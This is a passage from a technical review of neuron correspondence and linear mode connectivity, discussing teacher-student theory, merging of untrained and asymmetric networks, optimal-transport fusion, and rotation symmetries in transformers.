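Neurons might instead fall into distinct kinds. This case can be studied exactly by training "student" networks to reproduce the labels generated by a fixed "teacher" network. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) uses a teacher that sums M ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a sphere. Each student is also a sum of ReLU neurons, but has m of them.

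The argument starts from an earlier result about students with at least M neurons and zero loss. Every neuron in such a student is either zero or a positive multiple of a teacher neuron, and the multipliers for each teacher neuron add up to 1. Two zero-loss students therefore contain the same M kinds of neuron. If m = M, each student has the teacher's neurons in some order, so the right permutation makes the students identical.

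Wider students can differ in how they split the teacher's neurons. Suppose the teacher has two neurons, w₁ and w₂, and each student has three. Student A splits w₁ into halves, and student B splits w₂:

| Student A | Student B | Merged network |
|---|---|---|
| ½w₁ | w₁ | ¾w₁ |
| w₂ | ½w₂ | ¾w₂ |
| ½w₁ | ½w₂ | ¼(w₁ + w₂) |

Let x₁ and x₂ be the input's components along w₁ and w₂. When both are positive, the merged network correctly outputs x₁ + x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the third neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.75 instead of 1, an error caused entirely by the mismatched pair.

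Zhan and colleagues assume that a student's surplus neurons fall at random among the M kinds, and simulations support this. They calculate the share of neurons that can have a partner of the same kind. By their calculation, this share is lowest in large networks when the width m is 2M. Their assumption implies a share of about 74% at that width and nearly the same at m = 3M. The share approaches 100% as m increases further.

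The barrier after matching follows a double-descent pattern. It falls as m approaches M, rises to a peak at about 2M, then falls again. Entezari and colleagues had already seen barriers in real networks rise and then fall as width increased, with the peak near the width needed to fit the training data.

For large m, the barrier shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. This rate does not depend on the input dimension because the student neurons lie along M fixed directions, so two students can differ only in the number and size of their copies of each teacher neuron. The proof assumes that the matched neurons account for the same share of every teacher neuron.

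In this setting, students of every width from M upwards recover the teacher perfectly, so they have learned the same neurons, yet the barrier between them rises and falls with width. At the peak, every neuron in one student still has a counterpart of the same kind in the other, but a one-to-one matching cannot pair a neuron with both of the halves it is split into in the other student. A matching that could divide a neuron among several partners would avoid the problem. In very wide students the barrier is low, but each neuron has many possible partners of the right kind, so the correspondence is between kinds of neuron.

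Students can also recover part of the teacher in deeper networks. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2020) proves that under mild conditions, once the training gradient is small on every example, each teacher neuron in the lowest layer has at least one student neuron specialised to it. Two students of the same teacher would then have at least those neurons in common. The result does not cover the higher layers or establish what the surplus student neurons do.

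Training may also end at an imperfect solution. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* identifies families of suboptimal solutions in two-layer ReLU students and explains why gradient-based training often ends at a small number of them. Two students that end at such solutions need not contain the same neurons, even if each has exactly as many neurons as the teacher. Real datasets have no known teacher, so we cannot use the analysis to determine whether image classifiers have a fixed set of neurons to recover.

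### Networks that have learned nothing

The sampling argument applies most directly to untrained networks, whose weights are independent draws. Entezari and colleagues prove a version of their conjecture for this case, using networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, with weights drawn from a uniform distribution. For any fixed input of standard length, there is very probably a permutation for which the merged network's output differs from the interpolated outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)).

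With ten inputs, halving the error requires about 17 million (2^24) times as many neurons. Ferbach and colleagues' bound reduces this factor to about a thousand. Their theorem for deep networks with normally distributed weights likewise applies to networks at initialisation.

These theorems only require the merged network to behave like a blend of two untrained ones, so it can be as useless as they are. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, found something stronger in an experiment:

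1. They trained two fully connected networks from different seeds on Fashion-MNIST for five passes over the data.
2. They computed a permutation by activation matching on the trained networks.
3. They applied it to the networks' original random weights and averaged those.

The averaged network classified images significantly better than chance, although neither set of random weights had been trained. In networks with one hidden layer, averaging more than two sets gradually improved accuracy.

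Benzing and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks already share a low-loss region, up to a permutation, before training. If so, a merge can succeed even if the matched neurons have learned nothing in common, so being able to match neurons does not by itself show that they learned the same features.

This should be interpreted cautiously because the permutation contains information about the task. An ordering of 2,048 neurons, the width of the hidden layers in one of their networks, can encode almost 20,000 bits, so choosing it after training is a way of fitting the data. Benzing and colleagues also found permutations that worked about equally well without training the networks, but they used the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the labels.

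Second, the result may mean that a neuron's random starting weights partly determine what it will later do. A permutation that pairs trained neurons would then also pair untrained neurons that were going to become similar. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that a permutation from the end of training also works at earlier stages, where weight matching fails to find one. In that case, the matched neurons might correspond after training, even though they do so partly because of their initial weights.

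In convolutional networks, by contrast, averaging the permuted random weights did not give accuracy notably above chance with any of the methods Benzing and colleagues used to find the permutation. A low barrier between trained convolutional networks therefore can't simply be left over from initialisation, so it is somewhat better evidence of shared learning. But in most of their convolutional experiments, a clear barrier remained after training and matching, even in wide networks, and it grew with the learning rate.

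### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem for deep networks assumes that the neurons in each layer are drawn independently. This is true at initialisation and approximately true after training in very wide networks with one hidden layer. Nobody has shown that it holds for trained deep networks, where each layer adapts to the others. Ferbach and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

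Drawing both networks from the same distribution also excludes many perfect solutions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier between two such solutions can be arbitrarily large, with an example that involves only rescaling. In a network that multiplies a positive input by two weights in succession, with a ReLU in between, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both reproduce the input, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives about three times the input. If (100, 0.01) replaces (10, 0.1), the average gives about 25 times the input. Each layer has only one neuron, so no permutation can lower the barrier. The paper suggests that linear connectivity appears in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions.

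Networks merge well at much smaller widths than the theoretical guarantees require. For a deep network with K outputs, Ferbach and colleagues bound the merged network's excess loss by 4√K·ε/δ², where δ is the probability of failure. With ten outputs and δ = 0.1, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00008. Even a network with one hidden layer and five inputs would then need around 10^20 neurons for the guarantee to hold, ignoring constants. In practice, MNIST networks with 784 inputs merge well with 512 neurons per layer.

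These widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work, especially if the weights vary in few dimensions. However, the argument depends on the matched weights being nearly equal. Ito and colleagues cite an earlier proof that two networks are linearly connected whenever a permutation brings the networks' weights close enough together. Their measurements showed that weight matching reduces this distance only modestly in real networks, so those merges must succeed for some other reason.

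Barriers fall as real networks become wider, as the theorems predict. But *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found the same trend without any matching, so the trend does not show that neurons have closer matches in wider layers. Measuring how similar matched neurons are at increasing widths would test this directly.

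## Networks built so that each neuron keeps its role

When two networks train from different seeds, which position in a layer takes on which role is random, so researchers have to search for a neuron's counterpart afterwards. Several groups have tried to fix each position's role in advance, so that neuron 12, for example, has the same role in every network. If they succeed, averaging the networks should work without reordering the neurons. Researchers can then also compare how well networks merge with and without this correspondence.

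### Copies of a partly trained network

The simplest way to give two networks the same neurons is to copy one network. Frankle and colleagues trained a network part of the way, copied it, and trained the copies with different randomness. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a setting in which networks are linearly connected without matching their neurons first. Each neuron has an obvious counterpart in the same position in the other copy, because both began the second stage with the same weights and the same partly formed role.

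Sharing only the initial weights is not enough to keep every neuron in its role. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights with the data in different orders. A merge of two ResNet20s classified 36.1% of images correctly, and weight matching raised this to 53.7%, so at least some neurons matched better with neurons in other positions.

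Merging copies of a network provides little evidence about networks trained from different seeds, because the copies inherit their common neurons from a single run. Copies that split late in training may also have such similar weights that averaging them changes almost nothing.

### Freezing some of the weights

Li, Li and colleagues looked for a way to keep each neuron in the same role throughout training. They reasoned that if some of each neuron's weights are frozen, two neurons can no longer swap roles freely, because the frozen weights do not move with them.

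They first deleted random weights from the shared initial network, so that each neuron kept a different set of connections. Merging improved, but the networks hardly learned when 80% or 90% of the weights were missing. They then froze the chosen weights at their initial values instead of deleting them. This raised the merged accuracy from 31.9% to 43.7% for plain networks with two hidden layers, and from 36.1% to 46.2% for the ResNet20s. Weight matching raised the plain networks' merged accuracy further, to 48.5%, so freezing had not fully tied each neuron's role to its position.

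Freezing can also help for a reason unrelated to roles. For networks with one hidden layer, Li, Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much the merged network's average output can differ from the interpolated outputs. The bound is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of incoming weights that they freeze. Freezing half the weights lowers the bound to 71% of its original value. They treat the unfrozen weights as independent random numbers, so the bound falls simply because the networks differ in fewer weights.

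### Asymmetric networks

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, started each network from different random weights but gave all of them the same fixed ones. In their asymmetric networks, each layer has the weight matrix

W' = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The mask M has a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each fixed one, and F holds the fixed values, which are random numbers. Every network shares M and F, while W differs from seed to seed.

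If no two neurons in a layer have the same pattern of fixed weights, the architecture alone distinguishes them. Reordering the first layer by a permutation P leaves the inputs in order, so the mask M, which marks the fixed weights, becomes PM. PM equals M only if P leaves every neuron in place. The second layer's inputs therefore also stay in order, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. Lim and colleagues prove this for fixed weights of zero.

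They also tried a second design, which multiplies each neuron's signal by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on a fixed random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, so the nonlinearity no longer acts on every neuron in the same way. The table gives the barriers in test loss at the midpoint. The graph network sorts computer science papers by subject, using the citations between them.

| | Ordinary | Ordinary, matched | Fixed gates | Fixed weights |
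|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet20, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Networks with fixed weights merged better without matching than ordinary networks did with matching. Adding gates helped much less. Fixing each neuron's constant instead of its weights left barriers between 3.8 and 10.6 for ResNet20, no better than in ordinary networks.

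#### The size of the fixed weights

The fixed weights had to be large. In the plain networks, most had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trainable weights. If a neuron in a layer of 512 has 64 fixed incoming weights, and its inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the fixed weights contribute a variance of 64 to its weighted sum and the 448 trainable ones contribute about 0.45. Two neurons in the same position in different networks therefore correlate at about 0.99 before training begins.

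So part of the correspondence in these networks is built in, and the neurons need not have learned anything in common. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the large fixed weights could change training in ways unrelated to symmetry. The asymmetric networks also learned more slowly. An ordinary ResNet took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. In a separate set of small ResNets, ordinary networks averaged 73.8% test accuracy and asymmetric ones 64.0%. Averaging may reduce accuracy less in networks that have learned less.

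Asymmetric networks are still almost as far apart in their weights as ordinary ones. In graph networks, the distance per weight was 0.000159 for asymmetric pairs and 0.000174 for ordinary pairs, although the barrier was about twenty times lower for the asymmetric pairs. The trainable weights can differ this much without harm if they affect a neuron's response less than the fixed ones do.

### What a neuron can compute, and at what cost

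Lim and colleagues proved that fixed weights of zero break the symmetry, but they needed large fixed weights to make merging work. Bürgin and colleagues explain this difference by considering what the neurons can do on the inputs they receive.

They define neuron identifiability as the consistent assignment of features to neurons across training seeds. A neuron's feature here is simply the function it computes, and the assignment is consistent if the same position computes approximately the same function in every run. They write neuron i of an asymmetric layer as

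hᵢ(x) = σ((fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ) · x),

where fᵢ holds its fixed weights, dᵢ marks which weights training can change, and wᵢ holds the trainable weights.

Suppose the inputs vary in only k dimensions, although each is a list of d numbers. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this variation. The neuron's response then depends only on the k numbers

a = Uᵀ(fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ).

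The values of *a* that a neuron can reach therefore describe all the functions it can compute. If every neuron can reach every value, they can all compute the same functions, however different their masks are. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels.

The proof that a identifies the function is more restrictive for ReLU, because it requires inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they fail this condition unless a later step recentres them. Bürgin and colleagues expect the results to hold under weaker assumptions.

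Different neurons may need very different weights to compute the same function. The realisation cost of a function for neuron i is the length ‖wᵢ‖ of the shortest trainable weight vector that lets the neuron compute it. Training tends to favour short weight vectors, even without weight decay, so it should tend to give each function to a neuron that can compute it with a short one.

To measure how firmly roles are tied to positions, Bürgin and colleagues calculate how much the sum of squared costs rises when two neurons exchange functions. If every reassignment raises the sum substantially, one assignment clearly has the lowest sum, and different seeds should arrive at it.

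#### Two neurons and four inputs

Bürgin and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. Two signals, s and t, reach the layer as four numbers:

(s, εs, t, εt),

where ε is between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 can use only the first and fourth numbers, and neuron 2 only the second and third. All other weights are fixed at zero. Suppose the task needs one neuron to compute ReLU(s) and the other to compute ReLU(t). The costs are:

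| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) | 1 | 1/ε |
| ReLU(t) | 1/ε | 1 |

Neuron 1 receives s at full strength, so it can represent s with a weight of 1. It receives t only as the faint copy εt, so representing t takes a weight of 1/ε. The reverse is true for neuron 2. If neuron 1 represents s and neuron 2 represents t, the squared weights add up to 2. With the roles swapped, they add up to 2/ε². When ε = 0.1, that is 200, or 198 more, so training should strongly favor the first assignment. When ε = 0, the swap is impossible.

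With ε = 1, both assignments have a cost of 2. The masks still differ, so the architecture is formally as asymmetric as before. But each neuron now receives both signals at full strength, and neither assignment is favoured. Two seeds could then end up with opposite assignments, and averaging the networks would pair the wrong neurons.

### Why few dimensions can restore the symmetry

The case ε = 1 resembles real data, in which a few underlying signals spread over many pixels or neurons. Bürgin and colleagues measure this spread by the coherence of the inputs, the largest diagonal entry of UUᵀ. Coherence is close to 1 when single coordinates carry whole signals and falls to k/d when the signals spread evenly. In the example it equals 1/(1 + ε²), so it falls from 0.99 to 0.5 as ε rises from 0.1 to 1. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when coherence is low, random masks very probably leave every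 neuron with nearly the same costs, so masks alone should do little to give each neuron a fixed role.

Large fixed weights instead give each neuron a starting function and add a penalty for moving away from it. When the fixed weights dominate, the penalty for swapping two neurons is approximately proportional to the squared distance between their fixed weights, after projection onto the k dimensions in which the inputs vary. Two neurons whose fixed weights differ only in other dimensions can therefore be swapped with almost no penalty.

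With few dimensions, the projected weights become crowded. Bürgin and colleagues find that the smallest gap between the projected weights of any two of m neurons shrinks roughly as m^(−2/k). Widening a layer from 64 to 512 neurons therefore reduces the gap by about 88% when k = 2, but by only about 12% when k = 32. Crowding probably also explains why fixing the constants failed. Each neuron has only one constant, so the fixed values all lie on a line, where many are close together.

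Swapping two neurons also reorders the inputs to the next layer, so that layer's fixed weights multiply different signals. This changes the network's output further unless the two neurons respond almost identically. Near-duplicate neurons can therefore remain interchangeable even in a strongly asymmetric network.

### Which networks give consistent assignments

To measure consistency, Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of networks and added up the activation correlations between neurons in the same position. They compared this total with the totals for the best permutation and for random permutations. The table combines their results with the barriers Lim and colleagues reported for gated networks.

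| | Score of the same-position pairing | Averaging without matching |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, fixed weights of zero | no better than random | large barrier |
| Plain network, fixed gates | no better than random | barrier modestly lower |
| Plain network, large fixed weights | close to the best | works |
| ResNet20, large fixed weights | close to the best | works partly |

The plain networks classified MNIST digits, and the ResNet20s, at eight times the standard width, classified CIFAR-10 images. With large fixed weights, pairing neurons by position scored close to the best pairing at every stage of training, as expected if those weights make same-position neurons correspond from the start. Fixing a larger share of the weights at zero did not produce strong consistency.

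A total score can fail to show that a minority of neurons match better with neurons at other positions. Counting the neurons whose best match is at the same position would be a more direct test.

Activation matching lowered the barrier between networks with zero-valued fixed weights about as well as it did between ordinary networks. It also helped ResNets trained with syre, which adds a fixed random number to every weight, even though their architecture is asymmetric. Asymmetric vision transformers with moderately large fixed weights merged better than ordinary ones, but the merged model was still far less accurate than the originals.

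#### Varying the data instead of the network

Bürgin and colleagues then varied the dimension of the data while keeping the type of network the same. They trained asymmetric networks with layers of 64 neurons on artificial data with five classes. The inputs had 128 numbers each but varied in only 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. With large fixed weights, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points for 2 dimensions, 15.7 for 8 and 6.1 for 32. Each figure averages only two pairs of networks, but the trend agrees with the theory. Estimated swap costs were often low with 2 dimensions and uniformly high with 32.

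When the fixed weights were zero, many swaps of two neurons' functions would have barely changed the weight norm, and some would have reduced it. Training had therefore not found the assignment of functions to neurons with the smallest norm. Training tends toward assignments with small norms, but this tendency does not by itself determine which neuron gets which role.

Another experiment removed the large fixed weights. The inputs carried two random signals, a and b, each copied into t of 20 positions, and the network had to compute ReLU(a + b). It had 128 hidden neurons, and each incoming weight had a 15% chance of being trainable, with the rest fixed at zero. Coherence is 1/t, so it falls as t rises.

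When t = 1, a neuron receives both signals with probability 0.15², so only about 3 of the 128 neurons can compute the target on their own. When t = 10, about 83 can. Across 50 pairs of unmatched networks for each value of t, Bürgin and colleagues found a low barrier when coherence was high and a high barrier when it was low.

This is the cleanest evidence that restricting which neurons can take a role makes averaging work, because no large shared weights keep the neurons aligned. However, with t = 1, only about 38 trainable weights receive any signal, compared with 384 when t = 10, so the two networks also have less room to differ.

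### Induced correspondence and ordinary networks

Most evidence about matching comes from networks trained in the usual way. In the experiments described here, researchers vary how firmly each neuron's role is tied to its position, then measure both the neuron assignments and how well the networks merge. The two change together in plain networks, which supports the claim that consistent roles make averaging possible. However, a successful merge does not imply consistent roles, because very wide networks can merge even when their neurons are paired at random.

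The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the experiments. For a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, Bürgin and colleagues assume that the response from each neuron's trainable part is at most a fraction β as large as the response from its fixed part. The merged layer's activations then differ from the average of the originals' by at most an amount proportional to β^(3/2). But when β is small, the two original layers already hardly differ, because both stay near the shared fixed part.

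Such networks are also limited in what they can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed weights dominate, a ReLU network with one hidden layer stays close to one with random, untrained features and cannot approximate certain functions well. Strong consistency can therefore limit feature learning, even though researchers usually compare neurons across seeds to study learned features.

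Ordinary networks have no shared fixed weights that tie roles to positions. If their neurons have counterparts across seeds, the data and training procedure must produce them, and the experiments with asymmetric networks do not test whether this happens. The asymmetric networks whose fixed weights were zero are the closest to ordinary training, and in them, neurons in the same position did not consistently have the same role. Matching made those networks easier to merge, but it is still uncertain what the matched neurons share.

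Asymmetric networks could still help researchers interpret matching in ordinary networks, because each neuron's correct partner is known in advance. Researchers could check how often activation matching and weight matching find that partner, and how strongly true partners correlate after training. They could also try the exchange experiment proposed earlier on these known partners. Those results would make it easier to judge the typical correlation of 0.4 between matched neurons in ordinary networks.

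## Soft matchings, rotations and transformers

Matched neurons may correlate weakly because they have no counterparts, or because a one-to-one pairing is the wrong kind of map between two layers. If one neuron in network A has the same function as two neurons in network B combined, no single neuron in B can match it fully. Less restrictive maps can be used to test whether the one-to-one pairing is the problem. In transformers, some of these maps are also exact symmetries, so two equivalent networks can differ in more than the order of their neurons.

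### Optimal-transport fusion

Singh and Jaggi's *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019) replaces the permutation with a transport map. Each neuron in a layer of width d carries a mass of 1/d, and T_ij is the amount of mass that goes from neuron j in B to neuron i in A. The method looks for the map with the lowest total cost,

Σ T_ij C_ij,

where C_ij is the distance between the two neurons' activations or weights. Every neuron must send or receive exactly its own mass. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) describes how the method works through the network from the input:

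1. Rewrite B's incoming weights with the map from the layer below, so that they refer to A's neurons.
2. Compute T for the current layer and use it to combine B's neurons into as many new ones as A has.
3. After the last layer, average A's weights with B's rewritten ones.

Suppose A's layer has three neurons and B's has two. Each neuron in A must receive a mass of 1/3, and each neuron in B must send 1/2. The optimal plan might send 1/3 from B1 to A1, 1/3 from B2 to A3, and the remaining 1/6 from each to A2. A2's partner is then an equal mixture of B1 and B2. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) lists fusing networks of different widths as an advantage of the method, though networks of different depths first need a rule for pairing their layers.

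Two seeds of one architecture have layers of equal width, and *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the optimal map between such layers is a permutation, which matches single neurons rather than mixtures. Any map between equal masses is a weighted average of permutations, so its transport cost is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one permutation must have a cost no higher than the map's. Optimal transport therefore does not show that mixtures match better than single neurons when the widths are equal. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) treats optimal transport as a generalisation of one-to-one assignment.

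Mixtures between equally wide layers appear only if the method favors them in some other way. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained soft permutations to lower the loss of the merged network. A soft permutation is a table of non-negative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to 1. In image-classifying transformers, this often improved the merged network near the midpoint, but the rewritten network B no longer computed exactly the same function.

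For example, replacing each of the absolute-value network's two neurons with an equal mixture of both would make the output zero everywhere. A soft permutation can therefore improve a merge by changing the function B computes, so the improvement does not show that B's neurons correspond to mixtures of A's.

Splitting a neuron is safer than mixing two because it can leave the network's function unchanged. Theus and colleagues note that ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x), so two weaker copies can replace one ReLU neuron. This is how wide students of the same teacher can differ while containing the same kinds of neuron. But the extra copy needs a free position, so this symmetry also reduces to a permutation when the widths are equal.

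### Partial merging and refitting

PLeaS, which merges only the closest pairs in each layer, relaxes one-to-one pairing in a different way. After choosing the pairs, Nasery and colleagues recompute the merged network's weights instead of averaging the original ones. If Z holds a layer's incoming activations and Z⁺ those of the next layer, they choose the matrix W that minimises

‖W(Z_A + P Z_B) − (Z_A⁺ + P⁺ Z_B⁺)‖².

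A least-squares refit then makes the merged network approximate the combined activations of the matched networks. This corrects variance collapse and other errors that weight averaging causes.

Nasery and colleagues started from two ResNet50s trained separately on ImageNet. They fine-tuned copies on four image styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and photographs) with the same 345 classes, then merged pairs that differed in both starting network and style. The table shows accuracy with activation matching, averaged over the six pairs of styles. Size is relative to one original network.

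| Size of merged network | Matching only | Matching and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 | 45.5% | 51.9% |
| 1.55 | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| 1.8 | 54.8% | 56.4% |

An ensemble, which is twice the size of one network, reached 57.4%. Refitting more than doubled the accuracy at the original size, but the gain depended on the matching. A similar least-squares method reached only 12.1% without the permutation and about 31% with it.

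Leaving some neurons unmerged helped even more than refitting. Keeping enough neurons separate to make the merged network 20% larger raised accuracy from 16.3% to 45.5% without any refitting. If every layer kept the same share separate, about a tenth of each original network's neurons would be unmerged. A small group of badly matched neurons therefore seems to cause much of the accuracy loss.

Other explanations are possible. The larger network has more capacity, and Nasery and colleagues put the extra neurons in the layers where they expected the largest gain in accuracy. The original networks were also trained on different styles of image, so some neurons may lack counterparts because of the data rather than the seed.

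PLeaS also ranks pairs by squared distance rather than correlation, so the neurons it leaves unmerged are not necessarily the least correlated. For two neurons with equal means, variance v and correlation ρ, the squared distance is 2v(1 − ρ). A pair with variance 4 and correlation 0.8 has a squared distance of 1.6, while a pair with variance 1 and correlation 0.4 has a squared distance of 1.2, so PLeaS would separate the better-correlated pair first. Ranking by correlation, and comparing the result with a random choice of unmerged neurons, would give a clearer estimate of how many neurons lack a counterpart.

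Nasery and colleagues also merged, without fine-tuning, two ResNet50s trained separately on ImageNet, which is closer to a comparison of seeds. Each original network classified 77.5% of images correctly. At the original size, matching and refitting gave 63.1%, over 9% better than matching alone. A merged network 1.4 times as large came within 2 points of the originals. By the same rough count, it would keep about a fifth of each network's neurons separate, so most neurons could share a position with their partners with little loss of accuracy. The refit makes this weaker evidence of correspondence, because the new weights can compensate for imperfect pairs.

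### What each part of a transformer allows

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, or an image as a sequence of patches. For each token or patch, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and contain ordinary neurons.

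Theus and colleagues, and later Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out which changes of weights leave the network's function intact:

| Component | Allowed map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | permutation | the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately |
| Attention heads | permutation of whole heads | the layer adds up the heads' outputs |
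| Coordinates inside a head | any invertible matrix | only products of weight matrices matter |
| Residual stream | one rotation or reflection for the whole network | normalisation depends only on the vector's length |

A rotation fails for feed-forward neurons because it does not commute with the nonlinearity. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, does not commute even with positive rescaling, although ReLU does.

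Inside an attention head, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how much attention one token pays to another, but only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The same holds for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. A single coordinate inside a head therefore has no fixed identity, so it makes more sense to compare heads by these products. Li and Shen add that some position encodings restrict the choice of M. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

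The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity. Before a layer reads it, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. Each layer's reading matrix can undo the rotation, and its writing matrix can apply it again. All the layers share one stream, so they must use the same rotation.

Many transformers also multiply each coordinate by a learned number after normalising. This would break the symmetry, but the numbers can be folded into the next weight matrix without changing the function. For LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the vector's mean, the subtraction must also be moved into the matrices that write to the stream.

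The coordinates of the residual stream are therefore arbitrary axes, not neurons in the sense used here.

### Vision transformers and small GPT-2 models

Theus and colleagues tested these maps on small transformers with six layers and eight heads per layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four seeds each, and two GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus. The residual stream had 256 coordinates in the vision models and 512 in the language models.

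Their version of weight matching finds the rotation that brings the two networks' residual-stream weights closest together, pairs the heads by comparing the products of their weight matrices, and pairs the feed-forward neurons as Ainsworth and colleagues did. Learned matching starts from this solution and adjusts the maps by gradient descent to lower the loss of merged networks near the midpoint. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

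| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they align the residual stream. Both permute the feed-forward neurons, so the remaining barrier in the fourth row comes from forcing the stream's arbitrary axes to match one to one. That barrier is not evidence that permutations are wrong for feed-forward neurons.

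Learned matching left the permutations of neurons and heads essentially unchanged and mainly refined the rotation. The rotation from weight matching looked almost random, with angles spread nearly evenly around the circle. The learned correction was much smaller, mostly within 45 degrees. When learned matching started from the weight matching solution, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared after one or two passes over the data, but without that starting point some barrier remained after 15 passes.

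The zero barriers result partly from fitting. A rotation of 512 coordinates has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, and learned matching fits them to make the merged network work. As with straight-through matching, this makes the zero barriers weaker evidence of correspondence. The drop in the barrier from 1.69 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10 after weight matching is better evidence that the two networks share structure.

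The permutations may have stayed unchanged because the feed-forward neurons were already paired correctly, or because the search failed to find a better pairing, since gradient descent can change a permutation only in jumps. A direct test would pair the feed-forward neurons at random, learn the rotation as before, and check whether a barrier returns. If no barrier returned, the low barriers would be no evidence about whether those neurons correspond. The ablations of Theus and colleagues don't include this control.

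Rotations can also connect networks of different widths. Theus and colleagues aligned vision transformers with 256 and 512 coordinates by mapping the smaller stream into the larger one. The loss rose near the smaller network, but they found zero-barrier paths closer to the larger one.

### Larger models

Li and Shen extended learned matching to public, independently trained models with up to several billion weights. Their changes included fitting the maps inside attention, which Theus and colleagues had not done, and representing the rotations in a form that is more stable to optimise. These changes account for most of the improvement over the earlier method in the table below. Fitting maps for both networks, instead of holding one fixed, lowered the barriers a little further. Li and Shen prove that this last step allows no new alignments, because any pair of maps is equivalent to a single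 map applied to one network. The extra gain must therefore come from an easier search. In the table, ViT-L is a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet images, and Pythia is a family of language models, tested here on text from Wikipedia.

| | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | Li and Shen, one network adjusted | Li and Shen, both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
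| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The 160-million-weight model has a barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen describe as near zero. That barrier multiplies perplexity (the exponential of a language model's loss) by about 1.2, so the merged model is still noticeably worse at predicting text. ViT-L kept at least 69% accuracy along the whole path.

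The barrier also stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, but it was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and optimisation may matter as well as scale. Their experiments used much larger models than the six-layer ones of Theus and colleagues.

Weight matching barely lowered the barrier in any of these models, and it raised the barrier in two of the Pythia models. Much of the improvement in the small transformers came from a method that never evaluated the merged network, while nearly all of the improvement in the larger ones came from maps fitted to the merged network's loss.

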